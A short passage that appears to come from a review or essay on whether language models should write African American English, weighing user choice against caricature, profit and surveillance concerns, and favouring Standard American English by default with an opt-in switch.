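The strongest argument for letting models write AAE is that it gives users a choice. When a model understands every variety but answers only in SAE, its developers have decided for users which variety is fit for a machine. *DiaLLM* holds that speakers should have the option even if many never use it. The main objection is that an imitation built from lyrics and advertising can turn into caricature, and a company can profit from a dialect whose speakers have lost jobs and homes because of it. Mire and colleagues add that even improving models' understanding of AAE could make it easier to surveil its speakers.

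The evidence supports replying in SAE by default and letting users switch to AAE, though Finch's raters and Sandoval's respondents may have been reacting partly to poor imitations of AAE they had seen before. Software that edits or completes what someone has written is a different case, because it can stop changing "fleek" to "flake" without writing any AAE itself.
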